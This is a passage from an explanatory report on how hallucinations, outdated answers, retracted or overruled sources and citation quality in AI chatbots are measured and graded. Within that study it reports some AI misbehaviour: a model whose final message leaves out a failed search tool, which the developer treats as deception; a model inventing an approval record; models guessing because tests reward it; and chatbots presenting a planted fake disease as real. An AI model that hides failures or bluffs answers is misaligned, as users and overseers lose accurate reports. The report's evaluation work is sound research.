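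Some of the answers marked incorrect may have been appropriate. Twenty questions came from earlier stages of the project, and half of them refer to things no longer in the workplace. With all three sources, Gemini scored 27.5% on these 20 questions and 86.25% on the other 80, so the old questions account for 14.5 of the 25.5 points it lost. A response that the workplace no longer contains the answer can be faithful and still be marked incorrect.

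Llama sometimes invented facts. It reported that someone called Omar had approved the final wording of a press release at 10:00 on 15 November 2026, although the workplace contained no record of this.

The test is small, each question ran only once, and the two scores are not independent because the software uses the same expected values for both. Gupta and colleagues also changed a scoring rule after the test, which gave Gemini two more correct answers and raised its score from 72.5% to 74.5%. The software also missed some abstentions. Without any documents, Llama scored 10% on the unanswerable questions, but it had declined to answer at least two of the questions that the software marked wrong.

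### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Without documents, Gemini scored 22.5% for correctness in the Orbit AI test, and 20 of those points came from declining the 20 questions that had no answer. Most tests give no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The other, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

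On a test that marks answers only as right or wrong, a model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which still beats declining on such a test. The researchers compare models to students who bluff in an exam, and argue that developers who optimise models for these tests teach them to guess. The same incentive applies to search-augmented models when a search does not produce a clear answer.

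Kalai and colleagues also argue that errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Their proof relates writing statements to judging them. Imagine a test with equal numbers of valid statements and random false ones, in which the probability that the model gives each statement decides whether it accepts it. If the model misjudges a share m of them, the share of errors in what it writes is at least

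2m − V/E − δ

where V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Every birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. A well-calibrated model that misjudged 30% of statements about birthdays would write false ones at least about 60% of the time. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the proof also implies that if 20% of them appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

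To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, with a threshold t stated in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at 0.9 it is 9. For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would already pay at a confidence of 67%.

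Here are the scores of two imaginary models on 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right-or-wrong score | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 − 3 × 30 = −20 |
| Declines when unsure | 65 | 5 | 30 | 65 | 65 − 3 × 5 = 50 |

The model that always answers scores higher under right-or-wrong grading but loses by 70 points with the penalty. If the two models differ only on the 30 questions that the cautious one declined, the other model guessed on those and got 5 right, about 17%, so the cautious model scores higher at any threshold above 17%.

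A published error rate also depends on its denominator. The cautious model's 5 errors are 5% of all questions, 7% of the answers it gave and 14% of the questions it did not get right. For the other model, the same three calculations give 30%, 30% and 100%.

Stating the threshold matters because a model needs the penalty to weigh the risk of a guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing models at several thresholds to see whether they become more cautious as the penalty rises. Their case rests on proofs and the survey of benchmarks, so they have not shown how much the change would reduce guessing in practice. The scoring also follows the falsehood definition, so a lucky guess earns a full point and an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated guideline loses three.

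### What developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's current flagship model, has a section called "Hallucinations". OpenAI tested the model on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The section reports how often a response contains any factual error, which it calls the response-level hallucination rate, and how often the model repeats the flagged error. Both measures use the falsehood definition because they count errors regardless of origin.

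According to OpenAI, Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison uses conversations that OpenAI chose because they are prone to hallucination, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The choice may also favour Astra. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, the test includes questions that Sol is known to have got wrong, and another model with the same overall accuracy would probably do better on them.

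The same report describes a test in which a task needs a web search but the search tool does not work. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's final message left out the tool failure ten times as often as Astra's. OpenAI treats this omission as deception and reports it separately from hallucinations. Under the no-basis definition, an answer presented as coming from a search would be a hallucination if the search never happened.

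Anthropic instead divides hallucinations into factual and input hallucinations and evaluates them separately, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The factual measure is close to the falsehood definition. Input hallucinations concern the material given to the model, such as the contents of a file, so they correspond to one half of the no-basis definition. In the summary of its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says only that "hallucination" is markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6, and that word could refer to either kind.

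In a summary in another card, from September 2026, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A test that counted only correct answers would have shown an improvement, but the new model's net accuracy score is slightly lower. If the net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, as the name suggests, it is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. In that case, the new model added more wrong answers than right ones, although the difference may be too small to matter.

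## Whether the information is still current

The statement "Alex Chriss is the chief executive of PayPal" was once true, but it was out of date by 1 March 2026, when Enrique Lores became chief executive. Because a true statement can become false over time, a grader has to judge it as of a particular date, normally the day the user asks.

Whether a source is current also depends on the date of the question. In the dose example, the 2019 guideline on tolumerin was current for a question asked in 2022 but is out of date for one asked in October 2026.

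In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) separate questions that name a date from questions about the present. "Who was the President of the USA in 2023?" will always have the same answer, while the answer to "Who is the President of the USA?" changes when a new president takes office. A user who leaves out the date wants the current answer, so the model has to determine today's date and whether its information is still current.

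### Three routes to an outdated answer

The 40 mg answer in the dose example came from an old guideline, but a model could give the same wrong answer for other reasons. Each one needs a different remedy:

| What happened | What would help | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembered 40 mg and did not search. | making it search, or training it on newer text | better ranking of search results |
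| The model searched and found only the 2019 guideline. | a search that prefers the latest edition or labels replaced ones | closer reading of the page |
| The search also found the 2025 guideline, but the model did not use it. | opening the page, or putting its text in the prompt | a fresher search index |

The final answer looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a tester needs the record of what the model searched for and opened. Asking the question again, first without search and then with the current guideline in the prompt, also helps.

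*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tests what language models have memorized, using 512 medical questions whose answers changed over the years according to systematic reviews. Eight models did better on the older answers than on the latest ones. The researchers read the models' explanations for wrong answers and found that outdated references were the most common cause. A model can therefore retain an old finding together with a real reference that once supported it.

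Ouyang and colleagues tested how outdated pages affect models' answers. They gave three open models passages from current and earlier versions of Wikipedia, along with the current date and the date each document last changed, and told the models to prefer the most recent information. The models were all from 2024. A right answer earned 1 point, an admission of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1. The models did fairly well when the search returned only current passages, but adding outdated ones lowered their scores by at least 20%. They did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant passages, because they often gave confident wrong answers in the first case and tended to say they were unsure in the second.

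### Current pages that models did not use

Walters and colleagues, who recorded the PayPal case, made the most detailed study of the third route. They used 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers report for the tested models. The facts include 62 changes to US drug labels, 52 company finance items, 47 athlete transfers and 43 deaths. Each has an old value and a new one, so the graders could separate outdated answers from other mistakes. About 120 facts that had not changed served as a comparison.

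The researchers first tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with the company's own live search. They then tested Luna and five open models, one of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of seven configurations. For each fact, all seven received the same ten stored search results and could open pages. The ten results always included a page with the current answer, so a poor search can't explain the outdated answers. The researchers added this page themselves for 62 of the 223 facts in this part of the study.

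Software graded whatever it could check mechanically, such as whether a name matched. Another language model helped with the rest, but it could only pass answers, not fail them. Humans made every adverse judgement that the software could not, and they read each citation before counting it as contradicted by the page it cited. The authors graded 4,108 answers by hand.

Search clearly helped. Without it, the seven configurations judged between 46% and 58% of claims correctly, leaving out abstentions, which is close to guessing. With search, their accuracy rose by 27 to 42 percentage points. The remaining errors were more common when a model relied on the short extracts in the search results:

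| What the model did | Outdated answers | Answers with a citation that its page contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 87 of 1,366 (6.4%) | 62 of 962 (6.4%) |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 17 of 990 (1.7%) | 11 of 683 (1.6%) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 8 of 632 (1.3%) | 29 of 1,258 (2.3%) |

This comparison does not prove that opening a page prevents errors, because the groups differ in other ways. The smallest model, Alibaba's qwen3-8b, opened no page in 76% of its searches and was also the least accurate on plain questions. The subject matters too. The extracts for sports questions contained the old club for 70% of the facts and the new one for 72%, so a model that read only the extracts often saw both. Sports answers from the open models account for 53 of the 87 outdated answers in the first row. Without them, the rates would be about 3.1% and 1.2% instead of 6.4%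 and 1.3%. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

Luna's own results also suggest that extracts are often enough. It opened no pages in 54% of its live searches and 10% of its searches of the stored results, yet its accuracy on plain questions was similar, at 93.5% and 91.8% respectively.

### Putting the page in the prompt

Another experiment provides better evidence of cause. Walters and colleagues took 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026 and asked three models whether a claim naming the old club was accurate, varying only the evidence. The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated claim, excluding empty replies.

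| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Ten search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Google's gemma made no errors when it had the page, and it had not opened a page in any of its 14 failures with the search results. Making it open pages would probably fix most of these failures. Qwen almost never accepted the old club when it had no evidence, but it accepted it in about a third of cases with the search results, perhaps because so many extracts named the old club. It still accepted the claim in 8 of 49 cases when it had the current page, so getting it to open more pages would solve only part of the problem.

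The researchers also examined the series of layers through which three models process text, using a prompt that stated the player's old club and included his current Wikipedia page. In qwen's failures, the new club was ahead partway through the upper layers, but the old one overtook it at the end. The page therefore had some influence, though not enough to change the answer. The old answer may not have come from memory, because the prompt also stated it. The researchers did not alter the layers to test their effect, and they note that the analysis does not establish the cause.

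### What a check of the citation would catch

When open questions asked for a source, the cited page contradicted the claim in 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers and 6 of 694 for current ones. Someone who opened the links would therefore have discovered most of the outdated answers. In the four-question scheme, these references exist (E is yes) and may be current, but they do not support the claims (S is no), and the conclusions are false (T is no).

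The error in the PayPal answer is harder to catch. The model cited a real article on PayPal's own site, normally a good source on who runs the company, and the article supported the claim. E and S are therefore both yes, but R is no because the article is out of date. A checker that only compares the claim with the cited page would pass the answer.

To find the error, the checker has to look for a newer source. The article's date is only a hint, since an old page about who founded PayPal could still be right. The model searched PayPal's site for "Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership", but a query that contains the claimed answer tends to find pages that agree with it. A search for the company's current chief executive, without a name, would probably have had a better chance of finding Lores.

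Asking for sources does not necessarily make a model check a claim. In another test, the researchers gave the models lists of facts about a person or drug, each with one outdated line among true ones. gpt-oss-120b failed to flag the outdated line in 17% of cases when asked for a verdict, and in 66% when asked for sources to go with the list. Six of the seven configurations did worse when asked for sources, which suggests a risk for anyone who asks a chatbot to add references to an existing text.

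Walters and colleagues list several limits. They tested only one proprietary model, Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 versions. Most prompts required a fixed answer line that let the model answer that it could not verify the claim. In a test without search, this line reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points, so Luna could fail more often in ordinary use. Contradicted citations were so rare for some models that a few grading errors would change their rates. Sports questions produced most of the severe failures.

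### Replaced guidelines

A publication date does not show whether a document is still current. A guideline from 2012 may still be the latest on its subject, while one from 2024 may already have been replaced. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the consequences in cancer care, where a model that follows an outdated guideline may assign the wrong stage to a tumour and so affect the choice of treatment. The model may also justify an outdated treatment with evidence that was valid under the earlier standard, which makes its explanation sound convincing.

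Giving a model the new guideline doesn't fully solve the problem. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to medical recommendations. Each model received the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline. A language model then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and included everything that had changed.

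| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Qwen3-4B failed to include the whole change in 41.5% of its answers, but only 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content, so the last column should not be read as a rate of outdated answers. Many of the other failures were omissions or mistakes about the strength of a recommendation or the patients it covers. These can still be serious. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, and 61 of the 144 they considered incomplete were also clinically wrong. The sample was more difficult than the full set, so that proportion may not apply generally.

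Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%. The share that fully included the change rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. The instruction apparently helped the model avoid outdated advice, but not apply the new advice completely.

### Retracted papers

To retract a paper is to withdraw it after publication. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, list the main reasons as plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and mistakes. They point out that the first three need not make the findings false. If a journal retracts a sound trial because it had already appeared elsewhere, R changes to no, but the conclusion can still be true.

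In September 2024, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers 30 times each, based on their titles and abstracts. The papers had all attracted a lot of attention online. Most had been retracted, and the rest had corrections or other public concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers received an average grade between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". The prompt did not ask about retractions, so the model may have known about these problems without mentioning them.

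The researchers then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. They left out papers whose only problem was duplication or ethics. About two thirds of the replies were positive to some degree, and the model called the claim false in only 1.1% of all replies. Some of the positive replies may have been right, because other research can support a retracted claim. But the model also accepted the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah species, although the only fossil is a forgery and the paper was retracted in 2012.

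In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models directly whether 161 of the high-profile papers had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. Without search, the models described between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. They often explained that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they only used the text in the prompt. False alarms were rare among 34,070 sound papers. When the models had the full text, about 0.1% of their clear answers were false alarms, but almost half of their replies gave no clear answer.

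Even when a model correctly answered "yes", its explanation was often wrong. For one sound mathematics paper, a model wrote a complete retraction notice that named the wrong journal and alleged plagiarism. The journal never published this notice, but a reader could easily take it as proof.

Chatbots flag more papers, but they also wrongly flag more sound ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* (2025) reports that Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions, and on 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound ones, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' papers. They may have relied partly on his reputation.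 In a second round three months later, some replies called a paper "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. It could still help if chatbots hedged much more often about retracted papers than about sound ones, but the article does not give those figures.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on a more typical research task. For each of 15 retracted papers, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions acceptably for 8 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, did not answer all five acceptably for any paper.

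In the overviews and article lists, Microsoft Copilot included a retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8. A low count could mean that a tool recognised the retractions or that it never found the papers, and Labenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which. The fifth question, "Why is [this paper] retracted?", also reveals the answer to the fourth, so a tool could answer correctly without having known that the paper was retracted.

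Software could avoid many of these errors by looking up each reference. Crossref, which registers DOIs, distributes the Retraction Watch database, and Labenbacher and colleagues recommend that tools check such records before showing an answer. The lookup needs the right DOI or title, so a mistake in the reference could hide a retraction.

### Overruled cases

When a US court overrules a decision, the decision is no longer binding precedent, but its text stays the same. A model can therefore quote it accurately and still give bad legal advice. In the test by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI gave "undue burden" as the standard for abortion cases, although that standard came from an overruled decision. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tasks for language models, notes that lawyers must check that a case they cite is still "good law".

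*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested whether models remember overrulings by asking for the year in which a case was overruled, and it also asked this about cases that had not been overruled. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognise an overruling when they have the text. They gave five models the later opinion from each of 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases and asked which case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73% correctly and GPT-5 71%. One answer about *Payne v. Tennessee* listed *South Carolina v. Gathers* but left out *Booth v. Maryland*, which *Payne* also overruled. A lawyer who relied on this answer could go on citing *Booth*.

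When the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 was right 75% of the time and Gemini 42%. Gemini answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs. Both models scored 100% when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but the right answer was always "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have scored the same.

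These results do not show how often models cite overruled cases, because the test gives the model the overruling opinion. A user who asks about an old decision usually will not supply that opinion, so the model must find it first.

### Answer keys that go out of date

Tests can become outdated as well. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the example of a question about the world's most populous country. The answer key of SelfAware, a test from 2023, lists China, but the right answer in 2025 was India. A model that searches the web and answers "India" is marked wrong, while one that answers "China" from old training data is marked right.

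The researchers took questions with changeable answers from five popular tests and used software to find the current answers online. They then measured how many answers in the tests' keys were out of date, and how often a model was marked wrong for giving the current answer. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates among eight models.

| Test | Released | Key out of date by July 2025 | Current answer marked wrong |
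|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

These percentages apply only to questions whose answers can change, so the effect on a test's total score is smaller. The figure for BoolQ also looks too high, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the method, since a hand check found that about 10% of the retrieved answers did not match the evidence.

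One remedy is to put a date in the question. The correct answer to "Who was the chief executive of PayPal in January 2026?" will not change. But a dated question may test a different ability. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) changed the year in questions about medical guidelines so that an earlier version became the right answer. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on the latest versions. This seems to conflict with *Facts Fade Fast*, in which models did better on older answers. But the two tests use different material, and a model may remember an old recommendation without knowing which years it applied to.

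A key can also record several answers with their dates. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) used questions with a short timeline showing the answer in 2021, the previous answer and when each became true. For tolumerin, such a key would list 40 mg from 2019 and 20 mg from 2025. The grader would pick the latest entry that was valid on the date of the question. An answer of 40 mg in October 2026 would count as outdated, while 30 mg would count as some other error because it was never the limit. If the key had only the current answer, the grader could only mark both as wrong.

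Another option is to keep generating new answer keys. Ouyang and colleagues compare monthly copies of Wikipedia, pick out sentences in which a fact has changed and have a language model write a question with the new and old answers. If the fact changes again, the software updates the answer and keeps the earlier ones, marked as outdated. Their test had 96,124 questions at the time of the paper. The method depends on Wikipedia's editors, and some edits correct a mistake instead of recording a change in the world, so some answers marked as outdated were never true.

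Walters and colleagues also built a program that can generate a new set of facts from company filings, drug labels and other public records. Testers can use it to find changes that happened after later models were trained. But each new set contains different questions, so a model's score may rise or fall because the questions became easier or harder. To compare two models fairly, a tester should run both on the same set, with the same date in the prompt.

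## Whether the source deserves trust

An up-to-date page can still be a poor source. Question R covers trustworthiness as well as currency. A source is trustworthy if its kind, origin and standing justify relying on it for the question asked. A company's website is a good source on who runs the company but a much weaker one on whether its products work.

### A disease that does not exist

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore, discoloured eyelids in people who look at screens for too long. The team mentioned it in blog posts and uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she wanted to show her students how a loose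 mention of a condition can become a full-blown disease in a language model. She made up a university and a researcher because she expected them to carry more weight than a company.

The preprints contained plenty of clues that they were fake. An online translator renders the lead author's name as "the Lying Loser". The text says that the entire paper is made up and its 50 participants do not exist, and it thanks colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* calls such information painfully obviously wrong. The clues are obvious to anyone who opens the preprints, but a chatbot's user sees only the chatbot's summary.

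Chatbots repeated the claims as fact. Microsoft Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Several chatbots gave corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned her screen time. The experiment shows that chatbots can present a planted disease to users as real, but it doesn't show how often they do so.

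Suppose a chatbot had told a user in 2025 that blue light causes bixonimania and cited one of the preprints. The preprint was on the server, so E is yes. It describes the disease as real, so a checker that compares the claim with the most relevant passage would also answer yes to S, but a person who read as far as the statement that the paper is made up should answer no. R is no because unknown authors from a nonexistent university had posted the paper without peer review, and T is no because there is no such disease.

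A harder case is an article by other researchers that cited one of the preprints. The article, a clinical study of darkened skin around the eyes in the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus*, described bixonimania as an emerging condition. A chatbot that cited it would have passed on E and S, and most graders would have accepted the journal for R too. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026. The preprints have also been retracted, and Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that they are no longer on the server. All three documents now fail on currency. Graders already had one reason to answer no to R for the preprints, but the retraction is the first reason they could easily have found for the article.

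### Why reliable cannot mean right

It is tempting to say that the bixonimania papers are unreliable because the disease is not real. But if a source counts as reliable only when its claim is true, R no longer measures anything separate. Take an answer that consists of a single cited claim, so that the claim is also the conclusion:

1. The document makes the claim (S is yes).
2. What the document claims is true (R is yes, under this definition).
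3. Therefore the conclusion is true (T is yes).

S and R together would then guarantee T. Conversely, if the document makes the claim and the claim is true, the document is reliable by definition. For any supported claim, R and T would always have the same answer, so a grader who had already answered T would learn nothing from R.

The definition also rules out mistakes in careful official documents and correct answers in anonymous forum posts, though both clearly occur. Readers usually consult a source because they do not know the answer, so they could not apply a test that requires knowing it.

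Graders therefore have to judge trustworthiness from features they can check without knowing the answer, such as who published the document, whether anyone reviewed it, why it was written and what standing its publisher has in the field. The bixonimania preprints fail this test because their university does not exist, and they would fail it even if the disease were real. Graders can also consider a source's record on other questions, since that record doesn't depend on the answer to this one.

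### How CITETRACE scores a citation

Seo and colleagues built a dataset called CITETRACE to apply this kind of judgement on a large scale. They took 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, with 400 from each of 28 communities. They chose communities where good answers require expertise and companies have an incentive to influence them, such as medicine, law, personal finance and home improvement.

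Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, the researchers put each question to ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The prompt asked for an accurate and comprehensive answer but gave no instructions about citations. The 112,000 answers contained about 1.27 million citations, and the researchers could download the cited page for 63% of these. After they removed code fragments and other unusable text, 761,495 citations remained.

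Each citation gets three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 is a failure. The first score is for purpose. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, classifies what the user wants (a fact, an explanation, instructions, a comparison or an opinion) and why somebody wrote the page (to promote, inform, instruct, report, discuss or give an opinion). A fixed table then gives a score for each combination. A promotional page scores 1 for a factual question but 3 for a comparison, where a list of product features may help.

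The second score is for suitability. The judge assigns the page to one of ten subjects and one of six types of source, and another table gives the score. These are five of its ten rows:

| Subject | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
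| Software and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums score highest for software because programmers test one another's solutions there. They get the lowest score in medicine because anonymous contributors are not accountable for clinical advice. No type of source can fail on everyday topics, since a bad recipe does little harm.

The third score, for fidelity, compares the citing text with the page. It is 5 if the page supports the main claim, 4 if the model overstates it, 3 if the page contradicts it, 2 if the model takes it from an unrelated context and 1 if the page does not contain it. Oddly, a contradiction does not count as a failure, although a doctor would surely consider it one of the worst errors. Only 1.1% of citations have this problem.

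The suitability score is meant to show whether a source suits the question, but it can miss a mismatch because the judge takes the subject from the cited page. If a model cites a personal blog post about cooking in answer to a medical question, the judge may classify the page as everyday life and give it a 4. This may not change the totals much, since most cited pages are probably on the same subject as the question.

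### How far to trust the judge

Three people labelled 200 examples for each of the judge's five tasks. The judge agreed with the majority on 83% of source types, 83.5% of subjects and about 90% of fidelity scores. Cohen's kappa was between 0.80 and 0.86.

A suitability score depends on two labels. If mistakes in them are independent, the judge gets both right only about 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.835). Not every mistake changes the result. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a post from a fitness app's website to answer a question about exercise after giving blood. The judge labelled the post as an individual's blog when it should have been labelled "company", but the result was the same because both types fail in medicine. The examples also included extra rare cases, so the judge may do better on ordinary citations.

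Seo and colleagues also checked the suitability table. Ten specialists in each subject rated the six types of source, and their consensus always differed from the table by less than two points. The specialists evidently agree on which kinds of source to prefer, but this does not show that claims from those sources are true more often.

### What the models cited

Overall, 27.1% of citations failed on suitability, 30.6% on fidelity and 5.1% on purpose. Blogs and social media made up 29.2% of the cited pages and companies 21.1%, compared with 17.5% for official bodies and 8.8% for research papers. In one of the worst cases, a user asked whether probiotics help prevent illness after a swim in dirty water, and Perplexity's Sonar cited a blog post from a probiotics seller that did not contain the claims it was cited for.

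The suitability rate depends heavily on the cut-off. A third of all citations scored exactly 3, and counting these as failures too would raise the rate to 60.4%. Counting only scores of 1 would lower it to 5.6%.

The failure rate was 38.3% for pages on medicine, law and finance and 21.1% for other subjects. Seo and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest where the stakes are highest. However, the table sets a stricter standard for these three subjects. If the models had cited the same mix of source types for every subject, about 57% of citations would have failed in medicine, law and finance and about 24% elsewhere. These estimates combine the table with the published counts and are not in the paper. The actual rate for the three subjects was well below 57%, so the models seem to have chosen better types of source there, though not enough to meet the stricter standard.

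The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because forums often blocked the download. But the software also missed PDF files, many of which are research papers or official reports. Including these files would probably lower the share of unsuitable sources, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

### Better sources or more faithful answers

The models differed widely, as these five show:

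| Model | Failed on suitability | Failed on fidelity | Citations to official bodies | Citations to blogs and social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 24.6% | 42.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.1% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 31.5% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.5% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |

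GPT-5 mostly chose suitable sources, but the judge often could not find its claims in them. Claude Haiku mostly kept to its sources but chose unsuitable ones almost four times as often as GPT-5 did. Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and suitability. It is at most a tendency, because Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Haiku on both.

The suitability finding is fairly solid because it depends only on the cited pages. The fidelity finding is weaker because the researchers did not extract the citing text in the same way for every company. For OpenAI's models, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, so a citation can fail if its source covers only the second sentence. For Anthropic's models, they used a field called "cited_text", which in Anthropic's search tool normally holds a short extract from the cited page, not a sentence from the answer. If the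 researchers used this field unchanged, the judge was comparing the page with an extract from itself, and Claude's failure rate would be much too low. The fitness-app example suggests they did, because the supposed sentence from Claude's answer repeats the page almost word for word.

Some of GPT-5's failures are also debatable. In one answer, it stated that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited an archived page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge gave this citation the lowest fidelity score because the figure is not on the page. But the page lists estimates of 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, or 0.63%, so 99.4% follows from a simple calculation. A judge that accepted reasonable inference would probably have passed the citation.

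Models from the same company tended to choose similar sources. The two Claude models differed by only 1.6 percentage points on suitability, even though Claude Sonnet cited more than twice as many pages per answer. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity less often than its standard model (18.0% versus 34.1%), but their suitability rates were almost the same. This suggests that the choice of sources depends largely on the company's search system, and that a model that writes more carefully won't necessarily cite better pages. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they had no way to give different models the same search results.

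The abstract attributes 88–96% of the variance in citation quality to the provider, but that figure describes only the differences between the models' averages. Individual citations vary far more, and the model that produced a citation explains only about 4% of the variation in suitability.

### Ten answers about fish oil

One user asked how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains. All ten models concluded that ordinary fish oil has almost none and that people should not confuse it with cod liver oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, which are much weaker evidence.

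Seo and colleagues' failure rates for this question (0% for Anthropic's models and 80–100% for Google's and Perplexity's) measure fidelity, not the quality of the sources. They are also based on very few citations, with one for Claude Haiku and two for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers report suitability scores for a question about limits on the price of VIX futures, which are contracts on expected stock market volatility. Anthropic's citations averaged 4.08, xAI's 3.00 and Perplexity's 2.00. Ten of Anthropic's 13 citations were to official or research sources, although its models cited such sources much less often overall. A single question can therefore show that sources differ, but it is a poor way to rank companies.

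### The expert's blog and the official mistake

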